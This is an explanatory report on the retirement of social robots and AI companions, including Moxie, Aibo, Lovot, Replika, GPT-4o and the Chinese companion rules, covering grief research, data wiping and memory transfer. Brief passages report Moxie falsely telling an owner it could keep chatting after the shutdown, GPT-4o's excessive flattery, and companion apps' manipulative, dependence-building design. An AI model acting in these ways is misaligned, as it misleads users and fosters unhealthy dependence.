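A body can also strengthen people's response to an agent. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which people generally perceived physical robots more favorably than virtual versions. In a separate experiment, children showed more empathy toward a robot in the room than toward its on-screen version. The evidence on trust is mixed. None of these experiments measured what happens when a robot leaves.

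### The end of Moxie

Embodied, a US startup, released Moxie in 2020, a 15-inch robot with an animated face, intended for children aged about 5 to 10. It cost $1,500 at first and $799 by the time the company failed.

When Moxie launched, Embodied emphasized how much the robot did on its own. Ackerman reported in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that 90% of the processing happened on the robot and that camera images stayed there. Data sent to the cloud was anonymized with a key the parent chose. However, Mozilla's privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, points out that data derived from the images, such as measurements of facial expressions, did leave the robot. Moxie also came to rely on a large language model in the cloud for open-ended conversation, so the 90% figure was a poor guide to what would work without the company.

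In the week of December 10, 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). A lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* gave no exact date but said that Moxie, its children's robot, would probably stop working "within days." Repairs, warranties, customer support and the parents' app would also end. Embodied offered no refunds, though it hoped to prioritize purchases from the previous 30 days if someone bought the company or its assets.

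The notice included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. The letter came from the "G.R.L.," the fictional robotics lab where Moxie's story begins. Embodied promised to delete personal data when the company dissolved, but any buyer would receive the data and decide how to use it. The notice didn't mention a way for families to save a copy first.

Embodied also told owners that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. Within weeks, a group of its former engineers had done so in part. Their software, OpenMoxie, turns a home computer into a replacement server:

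1. The family installs a final update, version 24.10.803, while Embodied's servers are still running. It prepares the robot to connect to a local server.
2. They install OpenMoxie on a computer that uses the same home network as the robot.
3. When the child speaks, OpenMoxie uses a paid OpenAI account to turn the speech into text and generate a reply.
4. The robot delivers the reply using the software still in its body.

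Owners had to complete the first step before Embodied's servers closed. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told them this would happen by January 30, 2025, and that any robot without the update and OpenMoxie would then stop working. The download could take an hour, and no support staff remained to help. Robots left in storage that January missed the update. Aaron, in *What Happens When Robots Die?*, suspects that many owners missed the deadline but gives no count.

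### What came back, and what the robot remembered

A second option came later, when Moxie Robots, a new company unconnected with Embodied, acquired the rights to the robot and began reactivating old units through a waiting list. It accepts robots with software from September 2022 or later, so some that missed Embodied's final update may still be usable. The company estimates that about 5% of robots have older software.

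The table compares the two routes. It draws on DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, and on the terms Moxie Robots offered in March 2026.

| | OpenMoxie | Moxie Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The family's computer, with speech recognition and chat from OpenAI | The company's servers |
| Activities | Daily Missions, Reading and Wild Workout, but not Ocean Explorer, Animal Faces or Story Maker | Reading, stories, meditation, dancing and others |
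| Controls for parents | A web page on the home network | A phone app, with options to export or delete data |
| Cost | OpenAI's usage charges | $39 a month or $348 a year |
| Child's earlier conversations | No import step in the instructions | Not transferred |

OpenMoxie starts with a new database on the family's computer. Anything the robot kept in its own storage might survive, but the setup instructions include no step for recovering what Embodied's servers held about the child. Moxie Robots tells owners that the robot "will NOT remember your child or the conversations from the past."

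Embodied had warned that a buyer would get its users' data, so the loss of that data was a better outcome than families worried about privacy might have expected. But for a child who was attached to the robot, the loss means that it has a familiar face and voice but no longer knows their name. Parents should explain this to the child before switching the robot on.

OpenMoxie lets parents remove activities a child dislikes and write simple conversations of their own, which Embodied didn't allow. But it still depends on a company's servers for speech and chat, and installing it requires Docker, a tool used mainly by programmers. Moxie Robots is easier to use, but it brings back the original risk of relying on one small company. Neither can do much about the batteries, which are wearing out and which Moxie Robots says owners cannot replace.

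### The work left to parents

*Rip Moxie* (2026), a case study of this shutdown, analyzes Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. It finds that makers of social robots often plan a user's first meetings with the robot carefully but give the last ones far less attention. Embodied had no structured way to end the relationship, so parents had to handle the emotional, technical and explanatory work themselves.

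Moxie's own replies could make that harder. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner named Heather asks the robot whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replied that it liked the idea because "we can keep chatting and have fun together." It then asked her to share a memory before they said goodbye. An adult can see that the two replies conflict, but a six-year-old might wait for the robot to start talking again.

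The study recommends that companies plan a robot's retirement in advance, and it redesigns Moxie's last interactions to support healthy emotional detachment. Even small changes by Embodied would have helped, such as giving Moxie a few accurate answers about the closure and letting families download a record of their time with the robot. Companies have to build these features while they are still selling robots, because a company that has run out of money can't develop them in its last week.

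The study relies on public posts, which overrepresent people upset enough to write or film something. It can show what went wrong for those families but not how many others had already lost interest in the robot. *I don’t Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 Americans and found that they also assigned part of the responsibility to people outside the company.

### Jibo and Aibo

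Jibo, an earlier home robot, could talk and rotate its head and body. In March 2019, it told its owners that its servers were about to close and performed a last dance. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) quotes part of the farewell: "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together." The farewell made the ending clear, but owners were given no way to keep the robot talking.

Sony's robot dog Aibo lasted longer because it depended less on servers and more on spare parts. Sony ended the original line in 2006 and stopped supporting its first generation in 2014. That year A-FUN, a company founded by a former Sony engineer, began repairing the dogs. For *The Lifecycle of Social Robots* (2024), Kamino, Šabanović and Jung interviewed A-FUN's managers, representatives of two robot makers, and thirteen owners in the Tokyo area.

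A repair could cost as much as $700 and take two weeks or more, with no guarantee of success. Sony no longer made the parts, so A-FUN took them from donated dogs, using five or six to refurbish one. Before dismantling the donated dogs, it held a Buddhist funeral for them, where each dog wore a tag with its family name and hometown. A-FUN arranged funerals for 60 to 70 dogs a year.

Many owners had already thrown away their broken robot dogs before A-FUN started its repairs. Moxie owners who believed Embodied's statement that local operation was impossible could have made the same mistake. A robot that no longer works is worth keeping for a few months after a shutdown, unless it is a safety hazard.

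### Moving a memory into another body

When a cloud assistant's server breaks, the provider moves the data to another one and the user notices nothing. Robot makers can do something similar if a copy of the memory exists outside the body. Groove X, the Japanese maker of a soft, wheeled companion called Lovot, described its order of preference to Kamino and colleagues:

1. Repair the body with new parts.
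2. If those run out, take parts from donated robots.
3. If that fails too, transfer the software and memories to a new Lovot.

Sharp offers memory transfer for RoBoHoN, its small humanoid robot, because it buys some components from other companies and can't promise that they will always be available.

A home robot's memories can survive the loss of its body only if they have already been backed up. After the Noto earthquake in January 2024, a Lovot owner asked whether they could take their robot to a shelter, and whether they would meet it again if its body broke. Kaname Hayashi, chief executive of Lovot's maker, Groove X, replied that its memories from before the disaster would be backed up if it was connected to the internet, so owners shouldn't feel guilty about leaving a Lovot behind. If a robot kept offline for privacy were destroyed, everything stored on it would be lost.

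These services also work within one company's products, where the new body has the same design and runs the same software. Groove X's representative called a Lovot's life "eternal," but that depends on Groove X staying in business. One Lovot owner, who planned to have the company take her robot back after her death, recognized this too.

Moxie Robots uses one memory for both the robot and an animated version on an iPad or iPhone. The character can be active in only one of them at a time, so two copies can't have separate conversations that the company would later have to merge.

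Not every owner wants a robot's memories transferred to a new body. A Lovot owner told Kamino and colleagues that he would be grateful for such a transfer after a fire, but an aibo owner found the idea confusing and doubted that people could cope with it emotionally. Some owners asked A-FUN not to remove scratches from their robot dogs during repairs because the marks, which no backup includes, recorded their life together. The owners in this study were enthusiasts aged 31 to 76, so their views may not represent people who bought a robot mainly to clean the floor.

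### Why skills and maps don't move easily

A memory such as "Grandma prefers green tea" means the same thing to any robot. A learned movement may not, because it often depends on the body that learned it. Consider a simple arm with two rigid sections of lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂. If the shoulder is at angle *θ*₁ and the elbow at angle *θ*₂, the hand is at:

Distance forward = *L*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *L*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

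Height = *L*₁ sin *θ*₁ + *L*₂ sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

Suppose the old robot's arm has two 30 cm sections, and the robot has learned to reach a mug by setting the shoulder to 60° and the elbow to −60°. This puts its hand 45 cm in front of the shoulder and 26 cm above it. If a successor with sections of 40 cm and 35 cm copies those angles, its hand stops 55 cm in front and about 35 cm above. It misses the mug by 13 cm and may knock over whatever is behind it.

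Storing the mug's position instead of the joint angles solves this part of the problem, because the new robot can calculate its own angles. Aaron recommends URDF, a standard file format for describing a robot's joints and sections, which would help with this calculation. URDF helps less with gripping a wet glass or folding a towel, which depend on the robot's fingers, motors and sense of touch. Modern robots often do these tasks with a neural network trained to turn camera images directly into motor commands. If the new robot's camera is 40 cm higher, every image will differ from those the network learned from.

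Researchers have made progress in transferring skills between robots by training one model on many kinds of robot. The Open X-Embodiment project, published in 2023, pooled data from 22 types of robot and found that this improved performance on several of them. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on one robot after learning them on another. Such models can give a successor a good general ability to fold towels, but they don't automatically pass on the way one family taught its old robot to fold them.

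Household maps have a similar problem. Many robots divide the floor into small squares and estimate the probability that each contains an obstacle. A vacuum cleaner scanning 10 cm above the floor detects the legs of a dining table and marks the space between them as free. A humanoid that relied on this map would walk into the tabletop. If the old robot navigated by recognizing pictures or furniture with its camera, a successor with only a laser scanner can't match those landmarks to its own readings.

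IEEE 1873 is a standard format for exchanging robot maps, but a map in that format will still lack a tabletop that the old robot never detected. Room names, the floor outline and areas the robot must not enter are more likely to transfer. The family should still supervise the new robot's first trip through the house, especially near stairs. As with saved lists of contacts, the instruction is more useful than the result, because a robot with different arms can still follow "mugs go on the shelf left of the sink".

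### Selling, inheriting or giving away a robot

A wipe before resale helps protect the old owner, but many people skip it. Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir of Northeastern University bought 86 used Amazon Echo Dot speakers and reported in 2021 that previous owners had not reset 61% of them. Even after a reset, the researchers could recover Wi-Fi passwords and account credentials. Flash memory spreads new data across different blocks to reduce wear, so old data can remain in blocks that the software no longer uses. Home robots commonly use the same kind of storage, and a robot with a camera could expose more about its owner than a speaker does.

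Wiping the device also can't erase images that have already left it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba vacuum had shared some online, including one of a woman on a toilet.

Before passing on a robot, an owner should:

1. Export anything the family wants to keep.
2. Delete the cloud data through the maker's app, while the servers still respond.
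3. Remove the robot from the account and disconnect any linked services.
4. Reset the robot, then switch it on to check that it asks for a new owner.
5. Change the Wi-Fi password, in case the old one survived the reset.

OpenMoxie adds a computer to this list because it keeps its database and logs in a folder there, and resetting the robot doesn't remove them. The owner should also cancel the OpenAI key that OpenMoxie used. If the maker's servers have closed and the robot can't reset itself, the safest choice is to have someone remove and destroy the robot's storage before disposal.

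Owners can also return the robot to its maker. Groove X refurbishes returned robots as "reborn Lovots," and Sony announced a foster program for its current aibo in 2023. Robots from both programs often go to hospitals and care homes. One RoBoHoN owner preferred to return her robots to Sharp because they contained personal information. She could have erased the data herself but didn't want to while she was alive, because the memories were "our accumulated history."

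Inheritance can make a wipe necessary for a different reason. Kamino and colleagues describe a man who took over his late mother's aibo. He looked like her, so the robot dog mistook him for her and came to him every day, searching for her. He and his wife found this so painful that they reset its memory. The reset also gave it a new birthday, but they still play with it at the hour his mother used to.

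### Designing for the end

In *Responsible Personalisation*, retirement is the last of six stages in the life of a personalized robot, after design, data collection, modeling, interaction and evaluation. Andriella and colleagues ask designers to do four things at this stage:

- delete or archive the user's data and the models learned from it;
- respect any withdrawal of consent;
- prevent personalized behavior from continuing unintentionally;
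- support people who have become attached to the robot.

The aibo that kept searching for its dead owner is an example of the third problem. The behavior came from recognizing a face, so deleting a name from a profile wouldn't have stopped it. A designer therefore needs to know which stored data produces each habit and to build the robot so that an owner can remove one habit without resetting everything.

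The four tasks can also conflict. Supporting a child who is attached to the robot may mean keeping a copy of its memory until someone can restore it, while respecting a parent's wishes may mean deleting that copy at once. A sensible default is for the company to let the family download the memory, then delete its own copy on a date the family knows in advance. If several people share a robot, each should be able to remove their own data without ending the robot's relationship with the others.

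Andriella and colleagues argue that a home robot should start forgetting long before it is retired. A robot that discards or updates old assumptions is less likely to act on outdated ones, and has less private information to leak when it is passed on. But automatic forgetting could also erase the old stories a family most wants to keep, so people need a way to mark what the robot should keep.

Research teams face these choices whenever they lend a robot to a family. Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, placed a robot with ten families for a week each in 2025. They had only four sets of equipment, so they had to reuse some. A team in that situation has to clear one family's data before the next family begins, and someone has to explain to the children where the robot is going.

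Some researchers deliberately interrupt people's contact with robots to study attachment. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that these studies need explicit measures to reduce harm, because commercial shutdowns have already shown how distressing forced separation can be.

Some research teams let families keep the robot after a study ends. Four years after one home study in 2021, 18 of the 19 families interviewed still had theirs, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Many still charged it or had found another use for it, such as playing music. This avoids a sudden separation, but the robot must be able to run without the research team's servers, and the team must first remove any data the family doesn't want kept.

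## How are attached users affected?

Some people grieve when a company shuts down or changes their AI companion, and some describe the loss as a death. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers and online posts. It shows that the distress can be severe, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

### The closure of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, had only a few days to reach its users. She got ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request on their forum, according to Scientific American.

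*Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) draws on 58 users' answers to open-ended questions about the loss, the decisions they made and how they coped. They wrote their answers in the days just before or after the shutdown, so they weren't recalling old feelings. Most understood the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, reports that some called it murder.

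The users knew that the companion was software. Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are." According to Syracuse University's account of the research, a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

Before the shutdown, users often worked with their companion to decide what to do. Most coped by saving its persona to recreate on another platform, and many sought support from each other in forums. Users gave their answers too soon to show whether a recreated companion satisfied them or whether their grief faded.

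Users who deleted the app without much concern probably never saw Banks's request. Many of those who answered said they had experienced loss or isolation, were introverts or identified as autistic. Losing the app may have affected them more than it affected the average subscriber.

### When the companion stays but changes

Earlier that year, Replika's users kept their companions, but the companions' behavior changed. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had gone along with a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject." Seven weeks later, Replika's parent company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

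*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of people's relationships with AI companions. In the first, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. In the second, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various things if they lost them forever. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing Replika.

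The third study used 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the update, posts per day rose from 93 to 374, and negative posts per day rose from 23 to 141. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points. That share barely changed in the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly around a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of roleplay very probably caused the rise.

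Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of the total), while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Some people were seriously distressed, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, but many more wrote as dissatisfied customers. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost their Replika altogether. The data stop at the end of February, when most days were still more negative than before the update, so they don't show when the anger and sadness subsided.

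To test the cause more directly, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected them but otherwise thought and acted as before. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. The table shows average mourning scores out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way to go back | Option to go back |
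|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

People mourned more when they felt the companion was no longer the same one. This fits earlier research finding that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories. The cold companion in the experiment had presumably forgotten nothing, so users could still feel that their companion has been replaced even if a provider moves every stored memory to a new model. The experiment didn't include a companion that stays warm but forgets everything, so it can't show how much memory matters compared with warmth.

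Having the option to go back helped only partly. When nothing had changed, offering that option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

Users can mourn a companion even when an update improves it. The fifth study divided 302 users into three groups. Mourning averaged 14 among those who imagined no change and 21 among those who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language. It averaged 40 among those who imagined that the companion could now talk with thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that both updated versions were technically more capable.

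These experiments measured reactions to a paragraph of text, and people are often poor at predicting how a future loss will feel. The Reddit posts show real reactions, but only from people who chose to post. Both kinds of evidence support the main finding that a change in a companion's behavior can cause grief even when the service keeps running. That finding is fairly solid because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

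### The two removals of GPT-4o

Some ChatGPT users treated GPT-4o as a companion, although it wasn't sold as one. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

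GPT-4o's reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that developers could still use the models in their own software through OpenAI's API.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had better personalities and let users choose a friendly style or adjust the warmth of the replies, and because only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Even so, 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. The figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could still use it, because people on the free plan couldn't select it.

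The figure is a poor measure of attachment to GPT-4o. Some of the users it counts may simply have liked how the model wrote, and some attached users may not have been counted because they left ChatGPT after the first removal.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again before GPT-4o's final retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. Critics had earlier faulted a version of GPT-4o for being so agreeable that it bordered on flattery. Some of what users missed may therefore have been this excessive agreeableness, which OpenAI had good reason to reduce.

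Users who switched to a newer model could lose that one too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. Anyone who had switched to one of them when GPT-4o was retired had to switch again 26 days later.

Two studies have analyzed the protest, which used the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons for opposing the removal. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and experienced its loss as a drop in productivity. Others had bonded with it and felt grief and betrayal. Because users could no longer choose their model, both complaints became a protest about fairness and autonomy.

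*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and nearly as many described people's experiences with GPT-4o. Another 11% were about organizing the campaign, and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. A further theme was the practical side of the transition, including notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready.

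These counts cover what protesters posted, and a few prolific accounts can produce a large share of such posts, so the counts can't show how many people were grieving. They suggest that OpenAI's conduct upset people about as much as losing the model did, so handling the retirement better might have prevented some of the anger.

### Rebuilding a companion on a newer model

People who lose an AI companion often try to get it back. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that coping with updates and loss was one of six main themes in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) examined how such users create, maintain and recover their companions, using more than 41,000 posts and comments, 43 survey responses and interviews.

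Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe how users usually try to restore a companion that has changed. Users rewrite the instructions that define it, change its settings or look for ways around new filters. If that fails, they export the conversations, write down its personality traits and build a copy on another service. They tend to keep trying while a change seems reversible and move toward acceptance once it seems final. In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) found similar talk of saving records and rebuilding personas on the Chinese network Weibo around a July 2026 shutdown.

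Some users avoid depending on a single model. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, three of whom had relationships with several models or personas at once. Some of the women had built their own programs to connect several models, although six of the ten had no programming experience before they started. While GPT-4o remained available through the API, someone with such a system could keep both the old model and the old memories.

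It is much less clear whether people accept a rebuilt companion when its model has changed. No published study appears to have measured how many users regard a rebuilt companion as the same one. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, which Alcívar Ponce and colleagues include in their review, reports interviews with 25 Replika users. Updates and glitches damaged trust and altered the companion's perceived identity, and some relationships ended as a result. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that doubts can remain even after a perfect restoration, since people who could return to the original companion still mourned more than people whose companion had never changed.

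Forums probably make rebuilding look more successful than it is. Someone who has recreated a partner has a reason to stay and share the method, while someone who found the copy unconvincing may leave. Researchers could learn more from a blind test in which they give two models the same memories and instructions, then ask users to pick out the one they knew. If users couldn't, part of their sense of loss would come from knowing about the switch.

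### Taking a robot away for eight weeks

The research above all starts with a real or imagined shutdown. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a trial that deliberately removed a companion and compared the results with those of a group that kept it. The trial involved 40 autistic children in China, aged 5 to 9, who already had a Qrobot at home.

Qrobot is a commercial desktop robot shaped like the penguin mascot of QQ, a Chinese messaging service. It talks, turns its head, tells stories, and runs quizzes and games, some about recognizing emotions. The children had used it for at most three months. After a first assessment, the researchers randomly assigned half the families to continue as usual and the other half to store the robot out of sight and reach for eight weeks.

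The researchers assessed the children at the start, after four weeks and at the end. Guardians filled in questionnaires about the child's interest in other people, empathy and anxiety, and the researchers also interviewed them twice. The children took a 28-point test on judging feelings from pictures of people's eyes, and answered questions about their own anxiety and low mood. The table shows the average scores at the start and end.

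| Measure | Source | Kept the robot | Put it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (higher is better) | Guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy (higher is better) | Guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Reading emotions in eyes (higher is better) | Child's test | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | Guardian | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | Child | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |

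The robot seems to have calmed the children who kept it, while those who lost it became more interested in people and better at recognizing feelings. One boy began bringing his mother a picture book to read to him. Another child, who still had the robot, could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

Anxiety didn't rise in the group that lost the robot, which is the most important result for the question of retirement. One guardian said the child asked where it was a few times and adapted after about a week. None of the guardians' accounts described lasting distress. However, the children who lost the robot missed the drop in anxiety that the other group had. Meng and colleagues consider that drop a real benefit for autistic children, who often have problems with anxiety.

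Meng and colleagues suggest that a predictable, always-available companion may be so comfortable that a child has less reason to practice dealing with people. They call this a "comfort trap" and present it as a hypothesis, because they didn't measure how the children divided their time. Other changes at home could also explain the gains. Eleven of the 18 guardians in the withdrawal group with usable final data said that they or other caregivers led more shared activities, such as reading or playing outside. Nine reported more tablet or television time.

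The trial has several weaknesses:

- Guardians reported whether the family followed the instructions. All 18 said that the child had no access to the robot, but it kept no usage log that could confirm this. The amount of use in the other group also comes from guardians.
- The guardians who scored social motivation, empathy and anxiety knew which group their child was in. Those who had put the robot away may have looked harder for improvements. The eye test is less open to this bias, and it favored withdrawal too.
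- Children in the withdrawal group had received their autism diagnosis earlier on average, 21 months before the trial compared with 15. Adjusting for this didn't change the main results.
- Three children lacked usable data at the end, two of them from the withdrawal group. In groups of 20, even two children who had reacted badly would matter.

The children who kept the robot also changed more than one would expect, given that nothing new had happened to them. Over eight weeks, their self-reported anxiety scores fell by more than a third, and their guardians rated them as less sociable. The effects of long use may have been building up, but the scores may also reflect the families' knowledge of who got to keep the robot. Meng and colleagues treat the children's own answers cautiously because most of the children needed someone to read the questions aloud.

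The loss in the trial was also gentle. The researchers told guardians how to respond if a child was upset and let families pause, and children could have the robot back afterward. Moxie's owners couldn't pause the shutdown or count on getting a working robot back. A child who has owned a talking penguin for a few weeks is also in a very different position from an adult who has confided in a companion for two years. Still, the trial shows that losing a companion doesn't always harm the user, and that a well-supported withdrawal can coincide with improvement.

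### How common is severe grief?

No survey appears to have asked a random sample of users how they reacted to a real shutdown or update, so nobody has a reliable figure for how many attached users are affected.

*Emotional attachment to AI chatbots*, a 2026 survey of 7,027 adults in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, is the nearest evidence on how retirement affects attached users. According to Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, 35% missed their chatbot after several days without it, and 50% of companion chatbot users did. Silicon Canals reports that perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment. These numbers suggest that mild attachment is common. But people also miss their phones after several days, and the question wasn't about permanent loss. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues list the survey among studies of actual disruptions, which overstates its value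 as evidence on grief.

Counts from online communities don't show what share of users are attached. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts about Character.AI, about a fifth of those it analyzed. Some of the writers grieved after a character was deleted or became unavailable. But the study counted posts rather than people, and most of the app's users may never post about it.

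In a review of the wider literature, Alcívar Ponce and colleagues screened 977 records and kept 14 studies, many of them about Replika. They rated 13 of the studies as high in quality for their type, but most were exploratory and none supports conclusions about cause. Reports of depression, anxiety and withdrawal came largely from what users wrote or said, not from clinical diagnoses. The review included only work that was free to read, so it may have missed relevant studies.

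The follow-up periods are also short. Banks surveyed people within days of the closure, the Replika posts cover less than a month after the update, and Ling and Zou followed Weibo accounts for 12 days after the shutdown. The robot trial lasted eight weeks, and researchers didn't check on the children later. No researchers appear to have gone back to people six months or a year after they lost a companion, so it isn't known whether most recover quickly or whether some remain unwell.

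Researchers could also observe what people do, as well as asking how they feel. In the experiment behind *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants learned at the end that the servers would shut down and could then say goodbye to their AI or leave immediately. A provider planning a real retirement could record the same choice for all its users, including those who never post in a forum.

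### Is the attachment itself the problem?

Some critics think the harm begins long before a shutdown. Muldoon and Parke argue in *Cruel companionship* (2025) that companion apps turn intimacy into a product through emotionally manipulative design. They build on Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism," an attachment to something that hinders one's flourishing. In this view, grief after a shutdown is a symptom of what the product did to its users, and restoring the companion would prolong the harm.

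Several findings support this concern. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. Another study, *AI companionship or digital entrapment?*, examined 24 Reddit communities. According to Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, it describes people who used companions for 8 to more than 15 hours a day, and who cried and relapsed when they tried to stop. In the robot trial, the children who lost their robot became more sociable, which is also consistent with the concern.

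There is also evidence that AI companions help some users. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and an experiment in which companions reduced loneliness. A Character.AI user wrote that talking to a character "got me through a really dark time." An average across all users may not describe individual experiences well, since an app could help one person through a bad year and take over another's life.

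Users' distress at losing an agent doesn't show whether the attachment was healthy, because people grieve for partners who treated them badly as well as for good friends. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which deals with mental health apps, separates two explanations for the distress. It may be grief, an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, or it could resemble withdrawal from a behavioral addiction. The signs of addiction, which include preoccupation, loss of control and continued use despite harm, would be present while the app was still running, so a study that begins on the day of the shutdown will struggle to tell the two apart.

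A better study would measure people's sleep, mood and contact with others before a retirement and several months after it, and compare the changes with those in a similar group who kept their companion. If the people who lost theirs ended up better off, the critics would have a strong case, even if the first weeks had been painful. So far only the robot trial comes close to this design, and its results from 40 young children can't be assumed to hold for adults.

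Both sides can agree that an abrupt ending hurts people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), for instance, accepts that closing a service is sometimes essential but objects to doing it without a transition. They disagree about what the transition should lead to. If the relationship was helping the user, the provider should make it easy to move the companion to another service. But if it was taking the place of other people, a good copy elsewhere could prolong the problem while a new company profits from it.

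## How should a retirement be announced and carried out, and who is responsible?

In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba retired the companion characters on Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest chatbots, and handled it in different ways. Both chatbots had let people create "agents," characters with their own personality and memory of past chats. Doubao had 382 million monthly users that June, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. On July 3 and 4, the companies announced that the agents would close by July 15, the day new national rules on human-like AI took effect. Tencent also closed its companion service, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

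### What the Chinese rules require

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published rules for services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and teaching tools are exempt if they don't offer such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

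Adults may still have AI companions under these rules. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and no service may flatter users so heavily that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Three articles deal with endings:

- Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history.
- Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation to keep them.
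- Article 20 requires a provider that is closing a service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to publish a notice promptly.

The full text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), sets no minimum notice period. It doesn't require providers to give a reason, keep old chats readable after the closure or move a character to another service. Article 16 doesn't specify a format for copies, so it's unclear whether a provider complies if users have to copy their messages one at a time.

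Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is trivial for ByteDance. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat.

The rules didn't order Doubao or Qwen to close their agents. Doubao's notice cited a "product function adjustment," while *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) attributes both closures to uncertainty about the rules. *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (经济观察报, 2026) adds that users can get even a work tool to act as a companion, so a company with millions of user-made agents would struggle to supervise them all. In the same article, a lawyer favors moving companions into a separate app, as ByteDance did, so that ordinary tools don't have to meet the companion rules.

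### What Doubao and Qwen users could keep

The table combines the companies' notices, as reported by IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) and 北京商报's *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026).

| | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | July 3 | July 4 |
| Last conversations | July 15 | July 10 for human-like and user-made agents, according to one notice; July 15 for the rest |
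| Access to old chats after closure | Until October 15 | None |
| Suggested way to save chats | Screenshots or shared text | An export function in an updated version of the app |
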